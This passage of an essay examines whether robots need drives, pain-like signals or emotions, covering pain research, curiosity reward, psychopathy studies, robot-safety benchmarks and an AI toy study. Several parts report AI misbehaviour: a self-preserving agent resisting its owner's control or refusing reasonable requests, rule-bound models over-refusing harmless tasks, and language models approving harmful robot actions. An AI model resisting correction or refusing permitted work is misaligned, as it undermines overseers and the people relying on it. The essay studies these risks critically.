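With no swaps, the constant network was the most accurate. The homeostatic one was only slightly worse, up to about 10 swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps, or one every 100 images, the constant network's accuracy fell almost to chance (10% for ten digits), while the homeostatic network kept improving. The homeostatic network also did best on average when calm and stormy periods alternated, although it raised its learning rate quickly in a storm and lowered it slowly afterwards. The results were similar for pictures of clothing.

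This is good evidence that a network should adjust its learning rate when the world keeps changing, but weak evidence that having needs helps. Only the homeostatic network tried out a new rate before adopting it. A fair ablation would also let a network without needs try out rates, and would let it raise or lower its rate at every check without needing the right digit. That network would have more options and nothing at stake, and would probably do at least as well. Man and colleagues also didn't compare their network with Adam, a standard method that adjusts the size of learning steps automatically.

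Even the network's vulnerability is more limited than it sounds. Man and colleagues say that a network that misreads a digit can mispredict how the digit will affect it. But in their published pseudocode, the effect depends on the network's own label, not the true one, so a 3 misread as an 8 raises the rate, as the network predicted.

More recent work has mostly extended the proposal. *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) describes agents that can degrade and die, and suggests that they protect themselves by keeping as much control as they can over what could happen to them. *Artificial Id* (2026) proposes an internal drive for AI agents, which now get their direction largely from the software around them. It does not test the full design.

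*Synthetic Linguistic Agency* (2026) reports experiments on an artificial agent that makes requests and refusals to keep itself going and whose death is final because nothing resets it. The main pattern held up in independently formed populations, but they all ran in one scripted environment with the same settings. *Functional Emotion Without Character* adds that low power or a damaged sensor gives a machine a stake only if that condition is part of the control system, so telling a chatbot that its battery is low doesn't give it one.

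### Does the signal have to hurt?

Pain is the best test of whether self-protection needs something like a feeling, because some people are born unable to feel it. *Post-operative analgesic regime in a patient with congenital indifference to pain* estimates that the group of nerve disorders that includes this condition affects only a few hundred people worldwide. *A novel SCN9A splicing mutation in a compound heterozygous girl* reports that children with the condition bite their tongues and fingers, burn themselves and break bones, and that these injuries contribute to their shorter lives.

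*Case Report*, an article about a Chinese family, describes a 42-year-old man who could tell hot from cold but felt no pain from either. He often burned his fingers on cigarettes because sensing the heat didn't make him move his hand in time. By his thirties, repeated small injuries and fractures had left several joints unstable and deformed.

Reasoning can replace some of what pain does. *Congenital Insensitivity to Pain* describes a British girl who bit her fingers as a baby and showed no distress. By five she had learned not to, because adults had taught her and reasoned with her. But each hazard has to be taught separately, and somebody has to notice it first. When she broke a bone in her foot at four, nobody X-rayed it for weeks, because she didn't react as a child with a fracture would.

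The surgeon Paul Brand spent much of his career on the same problem in people who had lost sensation through leprosy. At a hospital in Carville, Louisiana, his team taught patients to test bathwater with a thermometer, check tool handles for sharp edges and change their shoes at least every five hours. The hospital carried out 27 amputations in the six years before the campaign and none in the next few years. So instruments and rules can provide much of the protection that pain normally gives, as long as people stick to them.

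Brand also found that much of this work is unconscious. When a colleague ran eight miles round the hospital corridors, pressure-sensitive socks showed that his weight gradually moved from the inner to the outer side of his foot without his deciding to shift it. Patients without sensation kept pounding the same spots. A robot could protect its legs in a similar way, without feeling pain, if it had a strain gauge in each leg and a rule that shifts the load when one joint has been under too much strain.

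Brand's team then tried to build an artificial pain system, with pressure sensors in gloves and socks that set off a warning. Patients ignored the sounds and lights. An electric shock to a part of the body that still had feeling was harder to ignore, but patients switched the system off before doing something that would trigger it. The system lacked a signal that its wearer couldn't turn off. Its failure is often taken to show that a warning has to hurt, but patients got round the shocks even though they hurt.

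A robot's designer can connect the damage sensor directly to the motors and give the planner no way to switch off the connection. Experiments with robot reflexes have taken roughly this approach. In 2016, Johannes Kuehn and Sami Haddadin demonstrated a robot arm with a sensitive fingertip that sorted harmful contacts into light, moderate and severe "pain". The arm drew back gently from a light contact, drew back faster from a moderate one, and went limp after a severe one to avoid further damage. More recently, a team at City University of Hong Kong built an electronic skin that sends a strong signal straight to the motors when pressure passes a threshold, bypassing the robot's central processor. These reflexes work because they are fast and take priority over other commands, and they would work equally well in a machine that felt nothing.

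A reflex that can never be overridden would sometimes be a mistake. If the mine robot is holding a cable that another robot is hanging from, letting go at the first sign of strain could destroy both machines' work. People can put up with pain for a good reason, and a robot may need a similar ability. A designer could allow a few exceptions, each with a time limit, without letting the planner cancel the reflex whenever it interferes with the plan.

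Pain makes people pull away, but it also makes them limp, rest, guard the wound and avoid whatever caused it. A robot with a cracked wheel would likewise need to drive slowly, choose smoother ground and turn back sooner until somebody repairs the wheel. A lasting damage signal that caused all these changes would be useful, and it would be an emotion-like state by the definition used here. If the designer adds damage to the variables in *D*, cracking a wheel is also a punishment, and the robot can learn to avoid the rocks that cracked it. A robot can therefore have pain's main functions in a form its designer can inspect, though whether the robot would feel pain is a separate question.

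### Curiosity and the television

A robot that received only homeostatic reward might find a reliable source of power and stay beside it, so it needs another incentive to enter the next tunnel. The usual solution is an extra reward for novelty or for prediction error. In the case of prediction error, the robot predicts what its camera will show next and receives more reward the more wrong it is. As it learns one tunnel, its predictions improve, the reward there shrinks, and unexplored tunnels begin to offer more reward than the familiar one.

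Deepak Pathak and colleagues tested a curiosity-driven agent on *Super Mario Bros.* in 2017. The agent received no points for doing well, but its curiosity took it through more than 30% of the first level. Curiosity can also discourage dying in a game, because death sends the agent back to a beginning it already knows. It is a poor substitute for self-protection outside a game, because a broken robot doesn't go back to the beginning.

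Another well-known weakness of curiosity is that random events can distract a curious agent. In 2018, Yuri Burda and colleagues put a television in a maze and let the agent change the channel to a random picture. The agent could always get another surprise by changing the channel, and it explored the maze much more slowly.

If each spot on a noisy screen is black (0) or white (1) with equal probability, the best prediction is always 0.5, which gives a squared error of 0.25 however long the agent watches. The error for a new tunnel might also start at 0.25 but fall to 0.01 as the agent learns. After that, an agent rewarded for prediction error gets 25 times as much reward from the screen as from the tunnel. For a robot in a mine, drifting silt or a failing camera could have the same effect as the screen.

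One remedy is to reward the fall in error instead of the error itself, just as homeostatic reward depends on the fall in *D*. The robot then receives a total reward of 0.24 from the tunnel and, on average, none from the noisy screen. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed rewarding learning progress this way in 1991. Learning progress is hard to measure, because a robot may need many visits to tell slow progress from luck.

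The 2025 review by Yoshida and colleagues describes curiosity and homeostatic reward as complementary, and together they can produce sensible behaviour. A robot with a full battery gains nothing by charging, so it explores. As its energy falls, charging becomes more rewarding. If a lack of knowledge counts as a lack, curiosity is a drive by the definition used here. It is also one of the few drives clearly worth building in, because a robot that only follows instructions can't investigate something nobody knew was there.

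### What a machine with needs may cost

In 2017, NASA sent its Cassini spacecraft to burn up in Saturn's atmosphere so that it could never crash into and contaminate one of the planet's moons. A spacecraft with self-preservation as its highest goal would have had a reason to resist. Most explorers face smaller versions of this conflict, because the most interesting places are often the most dangerous.

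*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a way to balance a task against the robot's own condition. An action's score is the task reward minus λ times a penalty for things like energy use, heat and strain. Suppose a sample at the bottom of a shaft is worth 5 and the wear from the trip carries a penalty of 2. If λ is 1, the trip scores 3 and the robot goes, but if λ is 3, the trip scores −1 and the robot stays. The owner can correct a bad value of λ as long as the robot doesn't control it.

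Some of the newer proposals make this harder. An agent that protects itself by controlling its surroundings may try to keep control that its owner wants back, and one that can refuse requests for the sake of its own survival may refuse a reasonable one. (A machine may also come to protect itself as a means to some other goal, a problem discussed later.) Man and colleagues see the danger, and ask of robots optimised for self-preservation, "what could possibly go wrong?" They cite the 2019 proposal, which would give such machines further feelings so that they can empathise with others. That would add a second hard problem. For most jobs it seems better to make staying intact a goal that the owner can rank below others or cancel.

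The machine could also be harmed, if it can suffer. In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a worldwide ban, until 2050, on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He argues that nobody understands consciousness or suffering well enough to rule out creating them by accident, and that software is easy to copy, so one mistake could cause enormous suffering. In his view, a system suffers only if it is conscious, has a model of itself, has states that it represents as bad, and can't recognise those states as representations.

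Machines with vulnerable bodies are an obvious worry here, because their designers deliberately give them states that are bad for them. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* describes a simulated agent with three competing needs. It says that a wrong inference about these needs moves the agent towards oblivion and "is registered in the form of distressing feelings". If that is true, anyone who runs the program repeatedly to collect data causes distress each time.

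This claim is very hard to verify. The researchers consider a test from animal research, in which zebrafish return to places where they have received drugs such as cocaine. The drugs have no nutritional value, and many scientists take this behavior as evidence that the fish like how they feel. The researchers predict that their agent would also return to a place whose signals falsely promised to meet a need, though they have not reported running the test. A critic could answer that this would only show that someone had hijacked the agent's reward signal. The researchers reply that human addiction fits the same description, but they accept that a machine with a faulty sensor and no experience could pass the test, so the case has to rest on how the agent works.

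That uncertainty supports Metzinger's caution, but it also makes his ban hard to apply, since researchers can't easily tell which experiments "knowingly risk" consciousness. A strict ban might stop the work that would help people recognise suffering in machines, and could delay useful robots for decades over a harm that may never occur. People who think consciousness requires a living body will put the risk very low for ordinary software, but they have less reason to be confident about the machines that Man and Damasio propose. According to the paper, even the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who defends a biological view of consciousness, accepts that physical robots could have real needs for energy and an intact structure.

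A designer can reduce the risk without settling this dispute. The mine robot can have a battery limit, a reflex that its planner can't switch off, a lasting record of damage and a reward for learning, without a model of itself as the one in trouble. Leaving that model out removes one of Metzinger's conditions for suffering. The model would be harder to leave out if the robot had to explain its condition to somebody or work out how it appeared to them.

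## Judging harm to a child

A robot alone in a flooded mine can damage little except itself, but one looking after a two-year-old can hurt her by gripping too hard, or let her get hurt by standing still while she climbs towards the stove. To avoid both, the robot has to judge what will harm her, and many people would say that only something that cares about the child can do that reliably.

Childcare is really several jobs, though, and caring may matter more for some than for others.

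| Job | What it demands | A typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Watching | Keeping track of where the child is and what she is doing | Tracking a blanket after the child has crawled out from under it |
| Spotting hazards | Connecting what is in view with what could happen next | Taking a coloured tablet for a sweet |
| Stepping in | Choosing an action that works in time and doesn't make things worse | Startling a child who is holding hot tea |
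| Feeding and washing | Gentle contact, and facts about allergies, choking and water | Serving whole grapes |
| Settling disputes | Working out who did what to whom, and what would be fair | Siding with whoever cries loudest |
| Comforting | Responding to distress so that the child recovers | Reciting advice to a sobbing toddler |

Some parts of judging harm to a child are no harder than watering a plant. A machine can check bath water with a thermometer and a set point near 37 °C, and it can record an allergy in a list. The first three jobs depend almost entirely on judging harm. A dispute over a toy truck is mostly about fairness until somebody gets hit. Comforting depends much more on attachment.

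### What robots do with children now

By late 2026, home robots mostly teach children and keep them company. In *机器人，离服务“一老一小”还有多远*, a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua, 潘 and 赵 (2026) describe a robot that can practise English with a child, help with coding, and play chess or hide-and-seek. Its maker, Weilai Buyuan, says that more than 500 households pay to use its robots. In *WAIC观察｜机器人进家*, for the business outlet Yicai, 胡 (2026) reports that the company rents the robots for 3,000 yuan a month and that they can also put toys away. Staff at two other makers, Fourier and Spirit AI, told Yicai that their displays of housework were only demonstrations and that the companies had no plans yet to put robots in homes.

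Reliability is the obvious obstacle. 苏 (2026), in *居家机器人，何时进家门？*, describes a test that the American company Figure published in September. Its robots tried to tidy living rooms, fold towels and make beds in 30 homes not used in their training, and completed the whole task about 56% of the time. Failing partway through is more serious when rescuing a child than when folding towels, because a rescue can't wait until somebody comes home to finish it. The article also notes that children and pets may enter a robot's working area at any moment, which makes even folding towels riskier in a home than in a factory.

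ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) calls the helpful, lifelike home robot "still mostly a pipe dream". Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), the information sheet for a model that plans robots' actions, bars customers from using the company's robotics models where a malfunction could foreseeably lead to death or injury, which plainly includes sole charge of a toddler.

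### From noticing to acting

Suppose a robot is making lunch while a two-year-old plays on the kitchen floor. She gets up and walks towards a pan whose handle sticks out over the edge of the stove. The robot has to do four things:

1. Notice the child, the pan and the handle.
2. Predict what may happen. Say there is a 2% chance that she burns herself in the next minute.
3. Weigh that against the cost of stepping in. Say a burn counts as 500 and interrupting her counts as 1.
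4. Act on the result.

The expected harm is 0.02 × 500 = 10, which is ten times the harm of an interruption, so the robot should step in. With these weights, it should step in whenever the chance of a burn is above 1 in 500, or 0.2%, which is well before a burn becomes likely.

However, "stepping in" can mean several things, each with its own drawbacks and its own effect on the danger. Here are some invented figures for the same minute.

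| Action | Chance of a burn afterwards | Expected harm | Cost of the action | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 2% | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Call her name | 1% | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Carry her out of the kitchen | 0% | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Turn the handle towards the wall | 0.1% | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The best action doesn't interrupt the child. A robot that picked her up whenever it detected danger would keep her just as safe, but she would spend much of the day being carried away from what she was doing.

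The weights can also be wrong. Suppose the child is stacking blocks, with a 0.01% chance each minute of an injury weighted at 500. The expected harm is 0.05 per minute, so the robot should leave her alone. If a designer who puts safety above everything else raises the weight to 50,000, the expected harm becomes 5. The robot then interrupts her every minute, so she never gets to build a tower or learn about balance.

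Raising the weight also doesn't help with a hazard the robot hasn't detected. If the robot misclassifies a hot stove as cold, it puts the chance of a burn at zero, and multiplying that by a weight of 50,000 still gives zero.

### What feeling would add to each step

Fear helps a parent notice a child near a stove before anything else. A robot also needs a way to prioritize what it notices, because it can't examine every object in the house with equal care. But the simulated nursemaid's filter already did this without fear. In the kitchen, a rule that keeps one camera on the child and another on the stove would meet much of this need.

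Feelings help least with predicting harm to a child. Nobody learns from fear that swallowing two small magnets is far more dangerous than swallowing one. Fear can also distort predictions, as when a parent who has just read about a rare accident overestimates how likely it is.

Having drives or emotions seems to matter more for weighing harm, particularly when the robot's instructions conflict with protecting the child. Suppose a child in the kitchen is about to get burned, but a parent has told the robot to stay out because the floor is wet. If the robot's software gives obeying an instruction a weight of 20 and the expected burn a weight of only 10, the robot stays in the hall and watches. A human babysitter would go in, probably without remembering the instruction until afterwards.

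The designer could have the robot choose in two stages. The robot first rules out every action that leaves the expected harm above 1, if a safer one is available, and then uses the instructions to choose among the rest. In the table, only carrying the child and turning the handle pass the first stage, so the parent's instruction can't outweigh the burn, whatever number it has. Giving burns a higher number would not ensure this, because someone could later give an instruction an even higher one.

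Feeling also seems to help with persistence. If the child comes back to the stove four times, a babysitter becomes more watchful each time, while a robot that assesses every approach afresh gives the same 2% estimate on the fifth visit as on the first. Or suppose somebody takes one of her grandmother's pills out of the child's mouth, but she may already have swallowed another. A good carer would count the pills, watch her for drowsiness all afternoon, put off other jobs and be much quicker to ring a doctor.

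A robot that did all this would have an emotion-like state worth building. The state could be simple, consisting of a stored record of what happened, a raised estimate of danger that fades slowly, and a list of processes that read the estimate. Evidence from people bears on whether it needs anything more.

### People who know and don't care

Research is mixed on whether psychopaths know perfectly well what is wrong and do it anyway because they don't care. The usual argument that a machine needs feelings to judge harm relies on this popular view. If the view is right, a machine with knowledge and no feelings might be a psychopath too.

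In 1995 the psychologist James Blair compared ten psychopaths with ten other offenders in British secure hospitals. He told them short stories in which a child hurt another child, damaged something, or broke a school rule, for instance by talking in class. He then asked whether the act would be all right if the teacher allowed it. Even young children usually answer that talking would then be fine but hitting would still be wrong. The other offenders made this distinction, but the psychopaths generally did not. The psychopaths were also less likely to mention the victim's suffering when explaining why an act was bad.

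Oddly, the psychopaths were too strict, judging talking in class to be wrong even if the teacher allowed it. Blair suspected that they couldn't tell moral wrongs from broken conventions and condemned everything to make a good impression. He proposed that most people have a mechanism that makes them stop when they see someone in distress, and that moral understanding grows out of it. On his account, psychopaths lack part of that understanding as well as concern for others.

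In a 2012 study, Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl asked 109 prisoners to identify which acts would be wrong even without a rule against them. They told the prisoners in advance how many such acts there were, which removed the incentive to call everything wrong. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse at this, although some components of the score, and IQ, did predict performance. The researchers concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to say that psychopaths can't know what is morally wrong.

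Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser had reached a bolder conclusion in 2010, in a paper called *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care*. They gave moral dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 people with no criminal record, and all three groups judged them in much the same way. With only 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. It also tested only moral judgment, so the claim that psychopaths don't care is inferred from what they are like in the rest of their lives.

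Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, the area involved in the Iowa gambling results, judge some moral dilemmas differently from other people. In 2007 Koenigs and colleagues presented 50 scenarios to six such patients, 12 patients with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The groups agreed about most of the scenarios, including ones where the harmful act was merely selfish. They disagreed about dilemmas in which someone must personally do something terrible to prevent something worse, for example by smothering a crying baby so that soldiers won't find and kill a group of villagers. The patients with ventromedial damage were much more willing to endorse the harmful act in these cases.

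These patients had grown up with healthy brains. In 1999, Anderson, Damasio and colleagues described two adults who had suffered similar damage before they were 16 months old. Unlike most patients injured as adults, they reasoned poorly about social and moral problems. One of them, a young mother, was dangerously insensitive to her baby's needs. Two people is a very small sample, but the comparison suggests that emotion may matter more for acquiring moral knowledge than for keeping it.

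### What follows for a machine

All this evidence is open to Sloman's objection about the horn and the engine. Two differences between these people and a robot seem to me to matter more.

A psychopath who robs someone wants the money. Lack of concern removes a brake, but something else has to press the accelerator. A robot with no drives wants nothing from the child, so its indifference is more like that of the watering device than that of a criminal. Its danger comes from the goals that people have given it, as when it goes on vacuuming while the child chokes. That is a problem of ranking goals, and a designer can inspect and change the ranking. (Robots that run on language models are less transparent, and may have picked up other tendencies from their training.)

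The other difference is in learning. If children learn what harm is partly by being upset when others are upset, a child without that reaction misses the lessons. A machine without it can get the same information from millions of descriptions of accidents. The machine might still learn badly, but anyone can check by testing it.

The frontal patients' judgments do give designers a reason for caution. A robot that only added up expected harms would agree with them about the baby, because several deaths count for more than one. Most healthy people feel a strong resistance to such an act even when they understand that it would save more lives. Nobody wants a childcare robot to smother a child because it has calculated that this would reduce total harm. A fixed limit on the robot's physical actions would serve the same purpose as human resistance, but it would have to apply regardless of the harms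 the robot predicted.

### Learning from a cry

Balkenius, Cañamero and colleagues (2016) argue in *Outline of a Sensory-Motor Perspective on Intrinsically Moral Agents* that a robot should learn right and wrong from its own experience, starting from a simulated physiology that makes some things good or bad for it. They also argue that social emotions should be central to its design. They object that rules like Isaac Asimov's, which forbid a robot to injure a human, require a perfect understanding of the situation and of every consequence.

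In one proposed example, a robot watches one person hit another. It recognises the cry of pain, works out who caused it, feels something like anger or compassion, and steps in. It also lowers the value it gives to hitting, just as if it had hit someone and seen the result.

The emotions in this design have a fairly simple form. The robot's state consists of four numbers, and its overall value is

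$$V = \text{hope} - \text{fear} + \text{relief} - \text{frustration}$$

After an event, the new value is the value of what happened minus the value of what the robot expected. Suppose the robot expects tickling to make the child laugh, worth 0.6, and she cries instead, worth −0.8. The result is −1.4, and tickling becomes less attractive. Shame is the expectation of other people's disapproval, and pride is the expectation of their praise. Balkenius and colleagues note that *V* is a value function in the reinforcement learning sense, and that their equation is related to the learning signal used in that field. So at this level, what they call a social emotion is a learned value that depends on how other people react.

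They list further abilities the robot would need, including perceiving causes, remembering which action led to which outcome, and inferring what other people are trying to do. They claim that because the robot learned each lesson through its own senses, it will be able to recognise the same situation again, which a rule written in a manual would not guarantee.

A toddler's reactions are a bad guide to harm. She screams when someone washes her hair or gives her medicine, and she is delighted with a mouthful of pills. A robot that learned from her reactions would withhold the medicine and give her the pills. It would do better to learn from her parents' reactions, and Balkenius and colleagues want robots to learn by watching others. But parents react to a swallowed magnet only if they know about it, and no family should have to suffer repeated scaldings for a robot to learn that hot water is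 dangerous.

The paper is a proposal with no experiment. Balkenius and colleagues admit that the robot has no language, would struggle with norms that depend on symbols, such as not flying a flag upside down, and would learn from people who may be poor examples. The lack of language is now the easiest of these problems to fix, and fixing it changes the argument, because a robot that understands the sentence "magnets can tear a child's bowel" can learn of the danger without anyone getting hurt.

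### Written rules and their failures

The rival view is that learned judgement plus fixed limits is enough. Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues (2025) tested a version of it at Google DeepMind in *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety*. They built a set of questions called ASIMOV, partly from photographs of homes and offices and partly from US hospital records of injuries. In a typical question, a recycling robot with a curious child beside it is told to ignore the child and crush the rubbish. The model judges whether the instruction is undesirable, and its score is how often it agrees with human judges.

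They then gave the model a "constitution", a list of rules in plain English placed before each question. Some lists were human-written, such as Asimov's three laws. A language model wrote others after an image generator had added dangers to ordinary photographs. In another set of runs, the researchers told the model that its sense of good and bad was reversed but that it must still obey any constitution it had. These are the scores for the model Gemini 1.5 Pro:

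| Rules | Normal | Values reversed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.6% | 33.6% |
| Asimov's three laws | 85.1% | 65.1% |
| Best generated constitution | 87.7% | 80.9% |

The model gained only about four points from the best set of rules when it had its ordinary values, but 47 when its values were reversed. This comparison slightly overstates the rules' benefit, because the model without rules had to answer a vaguer question. The reversed model is about as close as a machine gets to an agent that knows what people consider harmful and rejects their judgment, yet detailed rules still kept most of its answers acceptable. The rules worked because the model followed its instruction to obey them, which a model that had learned to disregard rules might not do.

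Rules can also fail. Sermanet and colleagues point out that a robot strictly following Asimov's first law might refuse to perform life-saving surgery because surgery injures the patient. A childcare robot with the same law might refuse to take out a splinter. To repair a rule, they have a language model look for a case where it gives the wrong result and write an amendment, which here replaces "never injure" with something closer to "minimise harm".

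In a live trial, Sermanet and colleagues' system refused to let someone cut a banana because one of its rules protected fragile items. Applied to grapes, the same rule would endanger a toddler, because whole grapes are a well-known choking hazard. The researchers conclude that interpreting rules requires common sense. That is probably right, so the fixed limits should be few and physical, such as a maximum grip force and never leaving a child alone in the bath, while learned judgement can handle decisions such as whether to cut fruit.

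### Testing the judgement

The successor to that benchmark separates the steps in judging harm quite well. In *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025) used hospital records to write 319 short scenarios and generate 287 realistic videos in which something safe becomes dangerous. One scenario is the three-year-old with the grandmother's pill. The model must predict the most likely injury, how severe it would be, and what would happen if someone told the grandmother at once.

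| Task | Result in September 2025 |
|---|---|
| Name the likely injury from text | 92.3%, average of three leading models |
| Judge whether the danger is severe | 88.7%, average of the same models |
| Judge what an action would do to the danger | 74%, best models |
| Judge how severe the danger is after the action | 66%, best models |
| Pick the last moment to step in, within half a second | 56% of videos, Gemini 2.5 Pro |

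The models' scores fall as the task gets closer to acting. This roughly resembles the gap between knowing and doing that people associate with psychopathy, but lack of concern is a poor explanation for it. The models were less accurate about the effects of actions and worse at interpreting video. GPT-5's score fell 40 points and Claude Opus 4.1's fell 27 when the task moved from text to video, and giving more weight to avoiding harm, however much, wouldn't restore those points.

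Judging harm is harder when a robot has to act quickly. Jindal and colleagues found that smaller, faster models, the kind a robot can run on board, were generally less accurate. On another part of the benchmark, all the models got better at keeping within a robot's physical limits when they reasoned for longer, but a robot has little time to reason when a toddler is near a stove.

In 2025, Hundt and colleagues tested whether language models would approve harmful tasks for a robot. Every model approved at least one task that could cause serious harm, and several accepted taking away a person's wheelchair or cane. A system that classes a wheelchair as furniture would treat moving it as tidying, and a robot could make the same mistake with a child's inhaler. The researchers also found a model proposing that a robot show disgust to people because of their religion, so giving a robot emotional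 expressions doesn't by itself make it kinder.

These models are now old, and newer ones are better. Google DeepMind's *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics* shows a model identifying the moment of danger in a video of a child near an electrical outlet. In *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, Hansen and Xu (2026) report that the company's July 2026 model finds the frame in which a key event happens with 91.3% accuracy and an average error of 0.96 seconds. The events include a cup becoming full, so the figures aren't comparable with those for preventing injuries. Still, an error of about a second is large when the event is a child letting go of a banister.

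Hansen and Xu also report that the model stops a humanoid robot when a person comes near and lets it resume only when the area is clear. This rule works well for a robot carrying boxes, but a childcare robot that followed it would freeze whenever the child came over, even if she came because she was choking. Their newer benchmark covers several things a carer needs to do, such as monitoring the surroundings and asking a human when the right action is unclear.

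Simulated tests are also incomplete. *From bits to atoms*, a 2026 survey of robot safety, describes a move from written questions towards interactive tests such as IS-Bench, where hazards develop while the robot works. But the survey also points out that resetting a simulation after a mistake doesn't show that a robot could physically recover from it.

### How many safe hours are enough

Suppose a company reports that its robot has looked after children for 3,000 hours without a serious injury. If injuries happen independently at an average rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in *T* hours is

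$$e^{-\lambda T}$$

If a robot causes an average of 1 injury per 1,000 hours, the probability that it completes 3,000 hours of testing without one is *e*⁻³, or about 5%. A company whose robot passes such a test can therefore say with 95% confidence that its injury rate is lower than that. In general, *T* hours without an injury show only that the rate is probably below 3/*T* per hour.

A robot that minds a child for four hours a day, 250 days a year, works 1,000 hours a year. At that rate of use, the clean record is compatible with nearly one serious injury per family per year, which no parent would accept from a babysitter. To show a rate below one injury per million hours, the company would need 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet working four hours every day in each of 500 homes would take about four years to reach that total. A single injury in that time would raise the requirement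 to about 4.7 million hours.

The software won't stay the same for four years. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) announced one Google DeepMind robotics model on 30 July 2026, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced the next 103 days later. In that time, the imaginary fleet would log 206,000 hours, enough to show a rate below about one per 69,000 hours. Strictly, the count then starts again, because the new model may fail in new ways.

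The kind of hours matters too. Hours when the child is asleep prove little, and hours when a parent is in the room are useful evidence only if the company counts every time the parent had to step in. Benchmarks have the same limits. Sermanet and colleagues found that a second model, given suitable rules for checking a robot's commands, got all seven of their driving cases right, but a checker that fails a third of the time would do that about one time in 17. Even a perfect score on the 287 videos would show only that a model probably fails on fewer than about 1% of such scenes. If a toddler meets five hazards an hour, a model that misses 1% of them would miss about one every 20 hours, though most of those misses would not lead to an injury.

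Showing that an emotion-like state makes a robot safer would be harder still. Suppose robots without it cause one serious injury per 100,000 hours and robots with it cause half as many. After a million hours of each, we would expect ten injuries from the first group and five from the second, but two identical groups would differ by at least five injuries about 30% of the time by chance.

Researchers can get an answer much sooner, and without hurting anyone, by studying near misses. They could send a motorised doll towards a hot stove 500 times for each version of the robot, mixed with trials in which the right response is to leave the doll alone. If one version acted too late 50 times and the other 25 times, chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 3 times in 1,000. The versions worth comparing are one with a lasting alarm that changes everything the robot does, one with a plain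 record of earlier approaches to the stove, and one with neither.

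## Comforting a child and forming a bond

Suppose the robot has carried the two-year-old away from the stove, and she is now safe but screaming. Judging harm correctly won't calm her down. When people say that a machine would need emotions to care for a child, they usually have comforting in mind. Comforting requires four things, and a machine could manage some of them without the others.

| Demand | Example | How to check it |
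|---|---|---|
| Recognising the emotion | Telling a frightened cry from a tired one | Compare the machine's answers with those of people who know the child |
| Responding fittingly | Finding the lost rabbit instead of singing a song | Time how long the child takes to settle and go back to playing |
| Being a stable figure | Behaving the same way next week and next year | Watch, over months, whom the child turns to when she is hurt |
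| Caring in fact | Minding whether she is all right | Disputed |

Researchers can test recognition and response in an afternoon. Stability takes much longer to test, and it depends on the family and the manufacturer as well as the machine. Caring is disputed partly because the word has two meanings. The first is having this child's welfare as a goal, and keeping to that goal when doing so is difficult and nobody is watching. Testers can look for that. The second meaning also requires a feeling, for which there is no agreed test.

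Recognising a child's emotions doesn't achieve much alone, because a good carer also works out their cause. According to China Daily's *Calls for ethical home robot boundaries* (2026), a humanoid companion robot from the Chinese company UBTech recognises more than 20 emotions with over 90% accuracy. But *The crying shame of robot nannies* (Sharkey and Sharkey, 2010) points out that a child who has lost her toy and a child who has been abused may both be crying, and they need very different responses.

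### What children attach to

Attachment is the bond that makes a small child seek out a particular person when she is frightened or hurt, and feel safe when that person is near. Research has established that a secure attachment depends on how well the carer reads the child's signals and how promptly and suitably they respond. The psychologist Mary Ainsworth and her colleagues found that mothers of insecurely attached babies tended to get this wrong, for instance by playing with a baby who was tired or feeding one who wanted company.

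Different failures of care tend to make a child insecure in different ways. Responses that don't suit the child can lead her to avoid the carer, while unpredictable ones can make her cling. A carer who is frightening, or too frightened to attend to the child, may leave her with no consistent way of seeking comfort.

Children also use a carer's face to find out what is safe. In one experiment, ten-month-olds crawled towards what looked like a sheer drop but was covered with clear plastic. The babies looked at their mothers and kept going if they saw a smile, but backed away if they saw fear. A robot that always smiled would not warn a child away from a dangerous staircase.

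The carer doesn't have to be a parent. Sharkey and Sharkey describe a study in which three- to five-year-olds with an attentive childminder had similar levels of cortisol, a stress hormone, to children at home with their mothers. Children in groups with less focused attention had higher levels. This is mildly encouraging for the use of machines as carers, because attentiveness is a matter of behaviour, which designers can work on.

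In the 1950s, Harry Harlow gave baby monkeys two artificial mothers, one of bare wire and one covered in soft cloth. The monkeys clung to the cloth mother even when the wire one supplied their milk, and they explored a strange room more bravely when the cloth mother was there. But they grew up rocking, clutching themselves and behaving oddly towards other monkeys. Monkeys raised with a cloth mother that swung from the ceiling developed more normally, and those raised with dogs did better still. A young animal can therefore bond with something that gives it far less than it needs, so a child's love for a robot is not evidence that the robot is good for her.

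### Fourteen children and a toy called Gabbo

In March 2026, Emily Goodacre and Jenny Gibson published the first systematic study of how toys that converse using generative AI may affect children up to age five. The University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* gives the main findings. The researchers surveyed early-years educators and held focus groups and workshops with practitioners and 19 leaders of children's charities. They also filmed 14 children playing with Gabbo, a soft toy made by Curio Interactive, at London children's centres. Afterwards they interviewed each child and a parent, and used a drawing activity to help the children talk.

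Gabbo often had trouble with ordinary conversation. It ignored children's interruptions and mistook parents' voices for the child's, and several children became visibly frustrated. When one five-year-old told Gabbo "I love you", the toy answered with "a friendly reminder" to keep to its guidelines and asked how the child wanted to go on.

A three-year-old told Gabbo he was sad. The toy misheard him, answered, "Don't worry! I'm a happy little bot. Let's keep the fun going," and asked what to talk about next. Goodacre and Gibson note that this reply may have signalled to him that his sadness was unimportant. When another three-year-old offered Gabbo an imaginary present, Gabbo said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject, which suggests that pretend play is hard for it too.

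The children still hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Goodacre thinks this may simply reflect vivid imaginations, but she worries that a child may start confiding in a toy instead of an adult and get comfort from neither. One practitioner feared that children would form an unhealthy relationship with a toy they "think loves them back, but doesn't".

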